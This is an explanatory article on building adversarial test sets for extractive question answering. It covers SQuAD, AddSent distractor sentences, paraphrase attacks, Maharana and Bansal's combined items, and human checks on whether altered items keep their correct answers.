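# Combining adversarial distractors with paraphrases to test language understanding

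## What do distractor tests and paraphrase tests each measure?

Researchers test computers' reading comprehension by having systems answer questions about large collections of passages. A high score can suggest that a system understands what it reads, and two kinds of stress test check whether it does. A distractor test adds a misleading sentence to the passage that resembles an answer but doesn't change the correct one. A paraphrase test rewords the question or the passage without changing the meaning. Some researchers apply both changes to the same item, and what the combination can add depends on what each change measures alone.

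### Extractive question answering and its scores

Much of the early work used a single dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid online workers wrote its 107,785 question-answer pairs about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to every question is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage. The task is called extractive question answering because the system only has to select the right words from the passage rather than compose a reply.

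One SQuAD passage opens by defining precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and then see that "under" is used for a cause, not a place.

Two scores are standard. Exact match gives a prediction 1 if it is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 if it is not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let precision $P$ be the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and recall $R$ the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction. Then

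$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". The scoring script ignores punctuation and articles, so the reference has four words and the prediction has two, both correct. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the script takes the best F1. It then averages over all questions, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. Near misses like "monsoon trough" are the main reason people scored only 77.0 on exact match in the original study, against 86.8 on F1.

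F1 suits systems that return only the answer span. A chat model tends to answer in whole sentences, and the extra words lower its F1 even when the answer is right. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) therefore scored such models by whether the reply contained a reference answer.

### Two opposite faults

A system is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. It is overstable if it keeps its answer even though the new wording changes the meaning.

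In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) distinguished oversensitivity from overstability by comparing reading comprehension with image recognition. An image classifier is oversensitive if it relabels a photograph after someone adds invisible noise. For text, they compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which shares most of its words but reports a different event. A system that accepts the second sentence as evidence about Tesla in 1880 is overstable.

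A paraphrase test measures oversensitivity, because the meaning is fixed and any change of answer is an error. A distractor test measures whether a system notices a change in meaning. The distractor is an added sentence that closely copies a statement that would answer the question, but with a name or date swapped so that it no longer does. A system that takes its answer from the distractor has treated the altered statement as if it were the unaltered one. This failure can look like oversensitivity because the system changes its answer while the correct answer stays the same.

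*DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has a separate subset for each fault. The over-sensitivity subset replaces the question with a paraphrase, after crowdworkers remove false paraphrases, and keeps the passage and answers. The over-stability subset uses passages that contain several named entities of the same type as the answer, and pairs each passage with a new question and answer.

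Passing one test is little evidence that a program would pass the other. A program that ignored the question and always returned the first name in the passage would show no oversensitivity, because rewording the question would never change its answer. A program that searched the passage for the question's exact phrasing would resist many distractors but fail badly on paraphrased questions.

### Added sentences: AddSent, 2017

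Jia and Liang discussed paraphrase and turned it down. It is the direct counterpart of invisible noise in an image, but automatic paraphrase was unreliable, because most edits to a sentence do change what it means. So they changed the meaning on purpose, in a new sentence at the end of the passage, and left the question, the answer and the original text alone. (They called the position somewhat arbitrary. A new first sentence would displace the topic sentence, and one in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.)

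Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and swaps names and numbers for close neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near one another. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program gives up and returns the original item.
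2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one stock answer for each of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. Around 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence for grammar, and three more discard any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

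AddSent then tries each surviving version on the system under test and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random and needs no access to the system.

On 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. The highest score under the attack was 46.6. Jia and Liang did not use twelve of the systems while developing the attack. Part of the drop occurs because AddSent uses whichever distractor sentence lowers a system's score most. The ensemble version of BiDAF, a widely used neural network of the time, scored 80.0 on the original questions, 46.9 with a random distractor and 34.2 with the worst one, so a random distractor was enough to cause about 33 of the 46 points lost.

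People who took the same test fell from 92.6 to 79.5 F1 under AddSent, but AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so occasional slips may explain much of that drop. With one random distractor, human F1 was 89.2. The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand. In one, the added sentence could pass for an answer because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, such as saying that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters". So few flawed items cannot account for a loss of 39 points.

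### Reworded questions, 2019

Two years later, Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, ran the test that Jia and Liang had skipped. A neural network rewrote SQuAD questions around words and phrases from a paraphrase database, and a second model discarded any result whose similarity to the original fell below 0.95. To deal with unreliable paraphrases that passed this filter, Gan and Ng paid crowdworkers to rate 3,000 of the remaining questions. The crowdworkers judged about 78% of them to have the same meaning as the original. Gan and Ng kept a question only if both of its raters accepted it, which left 1,062.

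The rewordings are slight, such as changing "incompatible with what" to "inconsistent with what", but all three systems in the study scored lower on the reworded questions. F1 fell by 3.15 points for BERT, 2.00 for DrQA and 3.34 for BiDAF. BERT, Google's pretrained language model, had by then passed the human score on SQuAD. In one published example, a system correctly answered "Second law of thermodynamics" to the original question, but answered "nonconservative forces" when "associated with" was changed to "related to".

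Gan and Ng also wrote a second, harsher set of 56 questions by hand. For each question, they found a wrong answer in the passage of the same type as the right one, then reworded the question using words that appeared near the wrong answer. One passage mentions that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for HDTV began with a special in 2009. The system answered 2009 when asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", but 1963 when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

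| System | F1, original questions | F1, light rewording (1,062) | F1, original questions | F1, rewording with words near a wrong answer (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

With 56 questions, each is worth 1.8 points of exact match, so the sizes of these drops are rough, but drops of 26 to 43 points are still hard to attribute to chance. It is harder to say what the second set measures. The rewording keeps the meaning the same, so a changed answer counts as oversensitivity. But it also adds words that appear near a wrong answer, which makes a sentence already in the passage act somewhat like a distractor.

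Gan and Ng also criticized AddSent because its sentences are unnatural and unlikely to appear in real passages, whereas people reword questions all the time. This is a good argument about how often the fault AddSent exposes would matter in use, but a weaker one about whether the fault exists.

Both sets of numbers are out of date, since they come from systems built in 2018 or earlier. Scores on distractor items rose as systems improved. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, ran more than 100 SQuAD systems on AddSent and found that each extra point of F1 on ordinary SQuAD went with about 1.5 extra points on AddSent. But ordinary scores explained only 73% of the variation in AddSent scores, compared with 89 to 99% on new questions about Wikipedia, newspaper, Reddit and Amazon text, which suggests that the distractor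 test measures something the ordinary score does not.

The gap has persisted. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) on plain SQuAD and measured an exact match of 85.46 on ordinary items and 68.90 on AddSent. The 2017 figures are F1 scores, so the two drops are not directly comparable. For large language models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports substantially lower question-answering scores on adversarial sets, including AddSent, than on ordinary SQuAD. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports a fall from 35.09% to 24.56% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, when an adversarial passage is added to the retrieved documents. For paraphrases, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 0.06 to 0.10 for two small models on reworded science questions.

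### Lexical overlap and the case for combining the tests

Lexical overlap is usually suspected as the reason one added sentence does so much damage. It means the words that two texts share, here the question and a sentence of the passage. The earlier question "What causes precipitation to fall?" has three content words, the ones that carry meaning of their own: "causes", "precipitation" and "fall". The answer sentence contains two of them, if "falls" counts as "fall". The sentences about the forms of precipitation and about how it develops contain one each, and the sentence about showers contains none. A program that picks the sentence with the highest count therefore finds the right one without understanding what falling is. It then needs a phrase of a suitable type, such as a year for a question that begins "In what year".

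Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the question writers to avoid the passage's own words and by switching off copy and paste. Their simple statistical model, which used both shared words and grammatical features, still picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Word matching alone was not enough, since a baseline that used little else scored about 20 F1, against 51 for the statistical model. But Jia and Liang cited an earlier argument that many SQuAD questions can be answered by matching keywords and guessing the type of answer, and AddSent seems designed to defeat that strategy. The NBC sentence keeps four of the six content words of the ABC question and supplies a phrase for the system to pick.

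A system that relies on overlap can still pass either test. Jia and Liang found that 41.5% of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still got right under AddSent shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. This is only a correlation, but the natural reading is that verbatim matches kept the system on the right sentence, and a paraphrase would remove them. Gan and Ng's results suggest how such a system could instead pass a paraphrase test and fail a distractor test. BERT lost about 3 points on lightly reworded questions and 26 on questions reworded to favour a wrong candidate. Losing some overlap with the answer sentence may do little harm unless another sentence has more overlap, as a distractor does.

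In a toy example, the passage is just the answer sentence about precipitation, and the system chooses whichever sentence shares the most content words with the question. The distractor is "Wind causes ash to drift", which shares the word "causes" with the question. The paraphrase changes the answer sentence to "Rain, snow and hail come down under gravity", which has no content words in common with the question.

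| Version of the item | Words shared with the answer sentence | Words shared with the distractor | Sentence chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | no distractor | right |
| Distractor only | 2 | 1 | right |
| Paraphrase only | 0 | no distractor | right |
| Both | 0 | 1 | wrong |

The system passes both separate tests without understanding anything. It passes the distractor test by relying on shared words, which a paraphrase would remove. It passes the paraphrase test because there is no competing sentence, which a distractor would add. Real systems do much more than count words, so it takes experiments to show whether they fail in this pattern. To find out, Maharana and Bansal (2020) put distractors and paraphrases into the same items in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*.

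## How is a combined test set built?

Maharana and Bansal alter SQuAD items with six automatic methods. Four add a misleading sentence to the passage, and two reword either the question or the sentence in the passage that contains the answer. A combined item has one added sentence and one rewording.

One of their published examples comes from a passage about the Normans, who "gave their name to Normandy, a region in France". The question is "In what country is Normandy located?" and the answer is "France".

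### The basic distractor: AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal (2018) revised AddSent to create AddSentDiverse in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They wanted to know why training on AddSent items had helped so little. After Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on such items, it did well on AddSent, but its F1 fell by more than 30% on a near-identical test that put the added sentence at the start of the passage and used a different list of fake answers.

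Wang and Bansal attributed this to AddSent being too regular. The distractor always comes last, and each type of answer has one stock replacement, such as "Chicago" for any place. A system can learn to skip the last sentence and avoid answering "Chicago" instead of learning to compare a sentence with the question.

AddSentDiverse builds its distractors much as AddSent does, but it makes two of the choices at random:

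- It inserts the distractor at a random position in the passage.
- It draws the fake answer from all the answers of the same type in SQuAD's training data.

For the Normandy question, the result is "D-Day is located in the country of Sweden." D-Day was the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944, so the two names occur in similar texts and have similar word vectors. The sentence is absurd, but it isn't about where Normandy is, so "France" is still the correct answer.

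Wang and Bansal trained a stronger model related to BiDAF on three sets of data and varied the distractor's position at test time. As in AddSent, they scored each item by the model's worst result across several distractors.

| Training data | F1, distractor last | F1, distractor first | F1, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 |
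| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 |

The system trained only on SQuAD did about equally badly wherever the distractor was placed. For the system trained on AddSent, position mattered a great deal, and 77% of its errors in the random-position test were still answers taken from the distractor. Randomizing the fake answers made a smaller difference. When the test used a different list of fake answers, F1 fell from 77.37 to 73.65 after training with a fixed list, and from 77.45 to 77.06 after training with random answers.

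So randomization matters most when a test set is used to test systems that have trained on distractors. For a system that hasn't, AddSentDiverse is probably about as hard as AddSent would be with the same number of attempts per item.

### Three variants of the distractor

AddKSentDiverse generates several distractors for the same passage and inserts each at its own random position. The Normandy passage might gain a sentence placing Brittany in Peru as well as the one about D-Day. The system has more wrong candidates to reject and a longer passage to read, and either could lower its score.

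AddAnswerPosition puts the correct answer inside a misleading sentence. A made-up example for the Normandy item is "D-Day is located in the country of France." A system that takes "France" from this sentence has the right word from the wrong place, but the usual scoring script would give it full marks. Maharana and Bansal therefore changed the script to check the answer's position as well as its words and give no credit if the position is wrong, which makes the score stricter than ordinary F1. The answer would still be correct for a user who only wanted to know the country, so a low score here is evidence about how the system found the answer, not about how often it would mislead a user.

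InvalidateAnswer deletes the answer sentence and adds a distractor to the passage. The passage no longer answers the question, so the system should decline to answer. SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 version of the dataset that added unanswerable questions, allows this response. Unlike the other three methods, InvalidateAnswer changes the correct response. A system that still answered "France" from general knowledge would be marked wrong, even though France is the right country.

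### The semantic difference check

A distractor that stays too close to the original sentence might be a correct answer. To prevent this, Maharana and Bansal run what they call a semantic difference check. A program extracts the original sentence's content phrases (named entities, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and at least two of these phrases must be missing from the distractor.

The sentence about D-Day passes because it contains none of "Normans", "people", "centuries", "Normandy", "region" or "France". But "Normandy lies within French borders" would also pass, because it leaves out most of the same phrases, even though it answers the question correctly. The check catches near-copies but can miss a true statement in different words, so the earlier step that swaps "Normandy" for "D-Day" has to prevent most of the distractors that would answer the question correctly.

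### Rewording the passage: PerturbAnswer

PerturbAnswer replaces words in the answer sentence with near-synonyms and keeps the sentence's structure. Researchers in this area call this kind of change semantic paraphrase. Maharana and Bansal adapted the method from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot et al., 2018), which attacked text classifiers by swapping words. PerturbAnswer works in four steps.

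1. A program selects the positions of content words in the answer sentence, leaving out any that fall inside the answer.
2. At the first position, it finds the word's 20 nearest neighbours in GloVe and writes a candidate sentence with each.
3. A language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, ranks the 20 candidates.
4. The program keeps the top candidate and repeats the process at the next position, starting from the sentence as it now stands.

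With five positions and 20 candidates for each, the language model ranks 5 × 20 = 100 sentences. Trying every combination of replacements would mean ranking 20⁵, or 3.2 million. But because the program fills one position at a time, an early bad choice stays in the sentence, and the program chooses later words to fit it.

Alzantot and colleagues used word replacement inside a genetic algorithm, which kept the candidates that pushed the classifier furthest towards a wrong label and recombined them over many rounds. Maharana and Bansal took only the replacement step for PerturbAnswer, so it doesn't query the system under test, and every system can receive the same reworded sentence.

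The use of GloVe here is a little awkward, because AddSent replaces a name with its GloVe neighbour to change the meaning, while PerturbAnswer uses GloVe neighbours to try to preserve it. Both can work, since words that occur in similar contexts include synonyms and rival names, but they also include antonyms. Wang and Bansal pointed out that word vectors of this kind don't capture antonymy, and they gave their own system extra features marking whether each word had a synonym or antonym in the other text. The language model in step 3 offers limited help with antonyms, because "the hotel was cheap" and "the hotel was expensive" are equally fluent.

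PerturbAnswer makes word matching harder only when it happens to replace a word that the question also contains. Changing "gave their name" to "lent their name" in the Normandy sentence would not make it harder, because the only content word that sentence shares with the question is "Normandy".

### Rewording the question: PerturbQuestion

PerturbQuestion is a syntactic paraphrase, a restatement with a different grammatical structure. It uses a neural network that Iyyer and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018). The network takes a sentence and a target grammatical pattern, and tries to express the sentence's meaning in that pattern.

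Maharana and Bansal generate ten candidates for each question and rank them by similarity to the original. They average the word vectors of each question and compute the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q,q') = \frac{\bar{v}_q \cdot \bar{v}_{q'}}{\lVert \bar{v}_q \rVert \, \lVert \bar{v}_{q'} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{v}_q$ is the average for the original question $q$, and $\bar{v}_{q'}$ is the average for the candidate $q'$. A value near 1 means the two questions use words with similar vectors.

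An average ignores word order, which is odd for a filter meant for syntactic paraphrases. "Who taught Plato?" and "Who did Plato teach?" would have similar averages, although the answer to the first is Socrates and the answer to the second could be Aristotle. Because an identical set of words gives a similarity of exactly 1, the ranking also favours candidates that keep the original words, which works against large reductions in overlap.

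Syntactic paraphrasing was used only on the question, and synonyms on the passage, because sentences in SQuAD passages tend to be long and complicated. When the network paraphrased them, it usually lost about half of the sentence, which could easily include the answer. Questions are shorter and lose less. Replacing single words in the passage leaves the rest of the sentence in place and keeps the answer as an unbroken span that the scoring script can find.

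This choice limits what comparing the two methods can show. PerturbAnswer puts synonyms in the passage, while PerturbQuestion changes the syntax of the question. If a system does worse on one of them, the cause could be the kind of paraphrase or the text that was changed. Separating these explanations would take two more conditions, synonyms in the question and new syntax in the passage. The second was ruled out in 2020 because the network had trouble with long sentences.

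### Counting the combinations

For each item, Maharana and Bansal choose one of the four distractor methods or none, which gives five options. They also choose one of the two paraphrase methods or none, which gives three.

| | No paraphrase | PerturbAnswer | PerturbQuestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | unaltered item | paraphrase only | paraphrase only |
| AddSentDiverse | distractor only | combined | combined |
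| AddKSentDiverse | distractor only | combined | combined |
| AddAnswerPosition | distractor only | combined | combined |
| InvalidateAnswer | answer removed | not listed | not listed |

The grid has 5 × 3 = 15 cells. Maharana and Bansal list twelve altered versions in an appendix, six of which are combined items. The other three cells are the unaltered item and the two pairings of InvalidateAnswer with a paraphrase. Pairing InvalidateAnswer with PerturbAnswer would make no sense, since InvalidateAnswer deletes the sentence that PerturbAnswer rewords, but it could have been paired with a reworded question.

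The larger figure of 90 applies to training. When Maharana and Bansal mix altered items into training data, they give each cell a probability of being applied, chosen from six equally spaced bins between 0 and 1. That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 options for one entry in a training mixture, though six of these pair no distractor with no paraphrase and so leave the item unchanged whatever the probability. A mixture can have several entries, and the number of possible mixtures is 90 raised to the number of entries, or 8,100 for two and 729,000 for three, so they search for good mixtures automatically. A test set doesn't need probabilities because every item in a given condition gets the same treatment.

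### One item in four conditions

The Normandy item shows what the cells mean for a reader that relies on shared words. Maharana and Bansal give both a distractor and a reworded question for it. The reworded question is "Where's Normandy?" (printed as "Normany"). The content words in the original question are "country", "Normandy" and "located".

The table's last column gives the overlap difference, which is the number of content words the question shares with the answer sentence minus the number it shares with the distractor. A negative value means that word matching favours the distractor. The correct answer is "France" throughout.

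| Condition | Question | Added sentence | Shared with answer sentence | Shared with distractor | Overlap difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | In what country is Normandy located? | none | 1 | no distractor | none |
| Distractor only | In what country is Normandy located? | D-Day is located in the country of Sweden. | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Paraphrase only | Where's Normandy? | none | 1 | no distractor | none |
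| Both | Where's Normandy? | D-Day is located in the country of Sweden. | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The combined item is easier than the distractor alone for a program that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question. Such a program would fail when only the distractor is present but succeed when the question is also reworded. The paraphrase removes "country" and "located", the two words that led the program to the distractor, and keeps "Normandy", which points to the right sentence.

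This is the opposite of what happened in the toy example about precipitation, where the paraphrase changed the answer sentence and removed the words that led to the right answer. A reworded question can remove words that pointed to either sentence, and the net effect depends on the item. (The misspelling would change the count again. "Normany" matches neither sentence exactly, so the overlap difference would be zero.)

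Maharana and Bansal report that combining the two kinds of change lowers scores more than either does alone. One item can't contradict an average over thousands, but it does show that adding a paraphrase to a distractor doesn't always make the wrong sentence more distracting.

### Which question does the distractor copy?

The table shows a distractor built from the original question, which is an assumption. The D-Day sentence clearly comes from that question, since it repeats "located" and "country", but Maharana and Bansal print it as an example of a distractor on its own. For combined items, they don't specify whether the program builds the distractor before or after it rewords the question. They promise to release their code, which would settle this, but their entry in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, links only to the paper and a video.

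The order can change the test considerably. For example, a paraphrase might turn the question from the description of AddSent, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", into "Which part of ABC gets its shows to American viewers?" The new question has six content words: "part", "ABC", "gets", "shows", "American" and "viewers".

If the program builds the distractor from the original question, it adds "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution" to the passage. This sentence shares no content words with the new question, so the paraphrase has removed the overlap that was supposed to make the distractor misleading. A system that still chose it would have to be responding to something else, such as similar meanings or a phrase of a suitable type.

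If the program builds the distractor from the reworded question, the result might be "The part of NBC that gets its shows to Canadian viewers is Central Park." This sentence shares four of the reworded question's six content words. The distractor is as close to the question as the original distractor was to the original question, while the answer sentence, written to match the old wording, is probably further away. A system that matches words would then do worse than it would with either change alone.

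The example exaggerates the difference, because PerturbQuestion usually keeps more of the original words. Still, a lower score on the combined items would support the word-matching explanation much better under the second order than under the first. Anyone repeating the experiment should choose the order in advance or test both.

PerturbAnswer avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't change the question. The distractor is the same whether the program builds it before or after the rewording, and only the question's overlap with the answer sentence can change. The three combinations that use PerturbAnswer are therefore the cleaner test of whether a distractor hurts performance more when the answer sentence shares fewer words with the question.

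### Tools that chain changes together

Later toolkits offer ready-made text changes that researchers can chain together. Xiao Wang and colleagues released an early one, *TextFlint*, in 2021. It offered both general changes and changes designed for particular tasks.

In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes an IBM Research service with a catalogue of 68 changes to text, each with a fixed name and definition. Users combine the changes themselves. Tran argues for the catalogue because researchers currently write their own versions of each change, so "typos" in one study may not be the same edit as "typos" in another. "Paraphrase" is similarly ambiguous, since it covers both PerturbAnswer and PerturbQuestion.

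Each call to perturber takes one piece of text and makes one change. To combine changes, the user feeds the output of one call into the next, and the order affects the result. If a user capitalizes each word of "hello world" and then removes the space, the output is "HelloWorld". If the user removes the space first, only one word is left to capitalize, so the output is "Helloworld".

One paraphrase in the catalogue changes the vocabulary but keeps the structure, and another changes the grammar but keeps the wording. These correspond roughly to the two paraphrase methods of 2020, except that a large language model now writes them. The entries that Tran classifies as natural, meaning-preserving edits include no distractor sentence, so anyone building combined items would have to generate the distractors elsewhere and add them to the passage.

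The order of rewording the passage and adding the distractor affects the test. Rewording the passage first leaves the distractor's wording intact. If the distractor is added first, rewording the whole passage changes the distractor too, and may remove the words it shares with the question.

Paraphrases also fall outside perturber's guarantee that the same input always gives the same output. Tran repeated the rule-based changes 20 times with each of five random seeds and got identical results, but excluded the 16 changes that call a language model. A researcher who requests a paraphrase separately for the paraphrase-only and combined conditions may therefore get two different wordings of the question, and any difference in score could come from the wording instead of the distractor. Generating each paraphrase once and reusing the saved copy in both conditions avoids this problem.

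The saved paraphrases would still need checking. Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge whether changed versions of six inputs kept their meaning. On average, it accepted 67% of the results from the meaning-preserving part of the catalogue. It accepted one rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

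## Do the combined items keep their correct answers?

A low score on altered items counts against a system only if the original answers are still correct. A combined item can fail this condition because the distractor is also a correct answer, or because the paraphrase changes the meaning of the question or passage.

### Damage in the published examples

Maharana and Bansal give an example of each of their methods, and some of the outputs contain obvious errors. PerturbAnswer, the synonym method, starts from a sentence saying that the UK "refused to sign the Social Charter" and was exempt from certain laws unless it agreed to be bound by them. In the output, the UK "repudiated to signature" the charter and is exempt unless it "consented to be related by the legislation". The first phrase is ungrammatical, but a reader can guess what it means. The second is worse because "related by" loses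 the idea that the laws would apply to the UK. A question about which charter the UK rejected would keep its correct answer, but a question about when the laws would apply might not.

PerturbQuestion can lose content too. The same table has another rewording of the Normandy question, "Where does Normany exist?" It misspells the name and drops the word "country", so the reader can no longer tell what kind of answer is expected. "A region in France" would be a reasonable reply, but it would get 0.5 for F1 and 0 for exact match because the reference answer is still "France".

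Questions are short, so losing one phrase can change the answer. Suppose the network shortened "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" to "In what year did Doctor Who begin?" The correct answer would change from 2009 to 1963, but the scoring script would mark 1963 wrong. The similarity ranking might not prevent this, since the two questions share most of their words.

Distractors are usually safer than paraphrases because they don't change the existing text. Maharana and Bansal examined 100 random pairs of original sentence and distractor, and found that their semantic difference check worked for 96. This shows that the two sentences differed enough in meaning, but it doesn't show that a reader would find a single correct answer in the finished passage.

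### Three human checks

Maharana and Bansal also had a person answer 96 altered items, 16 from each of the six methods. None was a combined item.

Two later groups ran larger checks. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) built an automatic attack that rewords the answer sentence and adds a distractor. They compared it with TextFooler, which only swaps in synonyms, and T3, which only adds a distracting sentence. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite exam questions by paraphrasing them, adding background or adding a wrong option.

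| Study | Items | Judges | What the judges did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharana and Bansal | 96, each altered by one method | one annotator | picked an answer | 85.6% correct |
| Cao and colleagues | 150 SQuAD items, each in three altered versions | 63 non-experts | saw the answer and marked it true, false or unanswerable | answer preserved: TASA 79.1%, TextFooler 79.9%, T3 85.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,800 questions, 600 for each group of changes | 30 people with at least a bachelor's degree | compared each question with the original and checked the recorded answer | 94% equivalent, 97% with the answer still correct |

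The 85.6% is hard to interpret. It isn't a whole number of items out of 96, so it may include partial credit. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be about 77% to 91%. With only 16 items per method, most of the roughly 14 errors could come from a single method.

People also make mistakes on unaltered questions. They scored 86.8 F1 in the original SQuAD study and 92.6 on Jia and Liang's sample, so the alterations may have lowered the annotator's score by only a few points. The comparison is loose because those scores come from the first version of SQuAD, while Maharana and Bansal used SQuAD 2.0. They don't report the same annotator's score on the unaltered versions of the 96 items, which would help to distinguish faulty items from ordinary mistakes.

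Cao and colleagues provide a better baseline, though not intentionally. T3 leaves the original passage unchanged, and the sentences it adds are often gibberish that could hardly contradict anything, such as "By by got to to these and 2012." The judges still rejected the answer in 14% of its items. Some of these rejections must be mistakes by the judges or faults in SQuAD. In the sample item from the judges' instructions, the question is "When did Luther and his wife live?" and the answer is "The Black Cloister", a former monastery. None of the three attacks changes the question, so this fault was already in SQuAD. The share of answers that TASA itself makes wrong is therefore probably closer to the 7-point gap between it and T3 than to the full 21% that the judges rejected. Even that gap is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

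But the 79.1% also covers items with only one of the two changes, because some SQuAD items have no word that TASA can reword or no name that it can swap. Of the items it made to attack BERT, only 50.2% have both changes, while 40.9% have only a distractor and 8.9% have only a paraphrase. If the distractor-only items were as sound as T3's and the paraphrase-only items as sound as TextFooler's, about 73% of the items with both changes would have to be sound to bring the average to 79.1%. The judges were also shown the answer, which makes it easier to overlook a second sentence that answers the question just as well.

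The figures from Zhu and colleagues are the highest, perhaps because paraphrases from a large language model are better than those made with a synonym list. Their judges found the recorded answer still correct in 96% of paraphrased questions, 97% of questions with added background and 99% of questions with an added option. They judged the three groups separately, although the main test applies all the changes to the same question. If the faults are independent, about 92% of the questions in the main test (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99) would keep their correct answer.

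A rewritten question can also keep its correct answer but test a different skill. One original question quotes the historian Edward Gibbon on Roman religion and asks for a summary of his view. The rewritten version omits the quotation and asks what Gibbon thought. The recorded answer is still correct, but the question now tests recall of Gibbon's views rather than comprehension of the quoted passage.

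### Synonyms that people reject

Synonym replacement has the worst record in human checks. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an altered text is a fair test only if it meets the test's stated constraints. They listed four kinds: the text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original spelling and not look tampered with. A test needn't impose all four, but a reading test clearly needs the text to keep its meaning.

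Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes made by two synonym attacks on text classifiers preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, from which PerturbAnswer takes its replacement step, averaged 2.70. Across the two attacks, 38% of the altered texts had new grammatical errors. Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had got better results by asking whether two texts were "similar", which people may say of any two texts that differ by only a few words.

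One review called a film "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed these to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but "baffling" is a criticism, so the new label was arguably correct. An attack that tries many replacements and keeps those that change the label will tend to collect cases like this. When Morris and colleagues required closer synonyms and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Stricter limits also exclude some good paraphrases, so some of the lost successes may have been valid.

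PerturbAnswer never queries the system, so it should produce fewer such cases. But its word vectors aren't adjusted to keep antonyms apart, unlike those in the two attacks that Morris and colleagues tested.

A follow-up, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), asked experienced crowdworkers whether individual replacement words kept the meaning of the originals. They generally disagreed that they did, whichever attack chose the replacement and whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. The study also confirmed that a word can fit its context well and still mean something else. Small error rates also add up within a sentence. If each replacement had a 95% chance of keeping the meaning, the chance that five independent replacements all kept it would be 77%.

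### How faults accumulate

A combined item is sound only if both the paraphrase and the distractor are sound. If 86% of paraphrases and 95% of distractors are sound, roughly in line with Maharana and Bansal's checks, and the two kinds of fault are independent, then about 82% of combined items are sound (0.86 × 0.95 = 0.817) and 18% are faulty.

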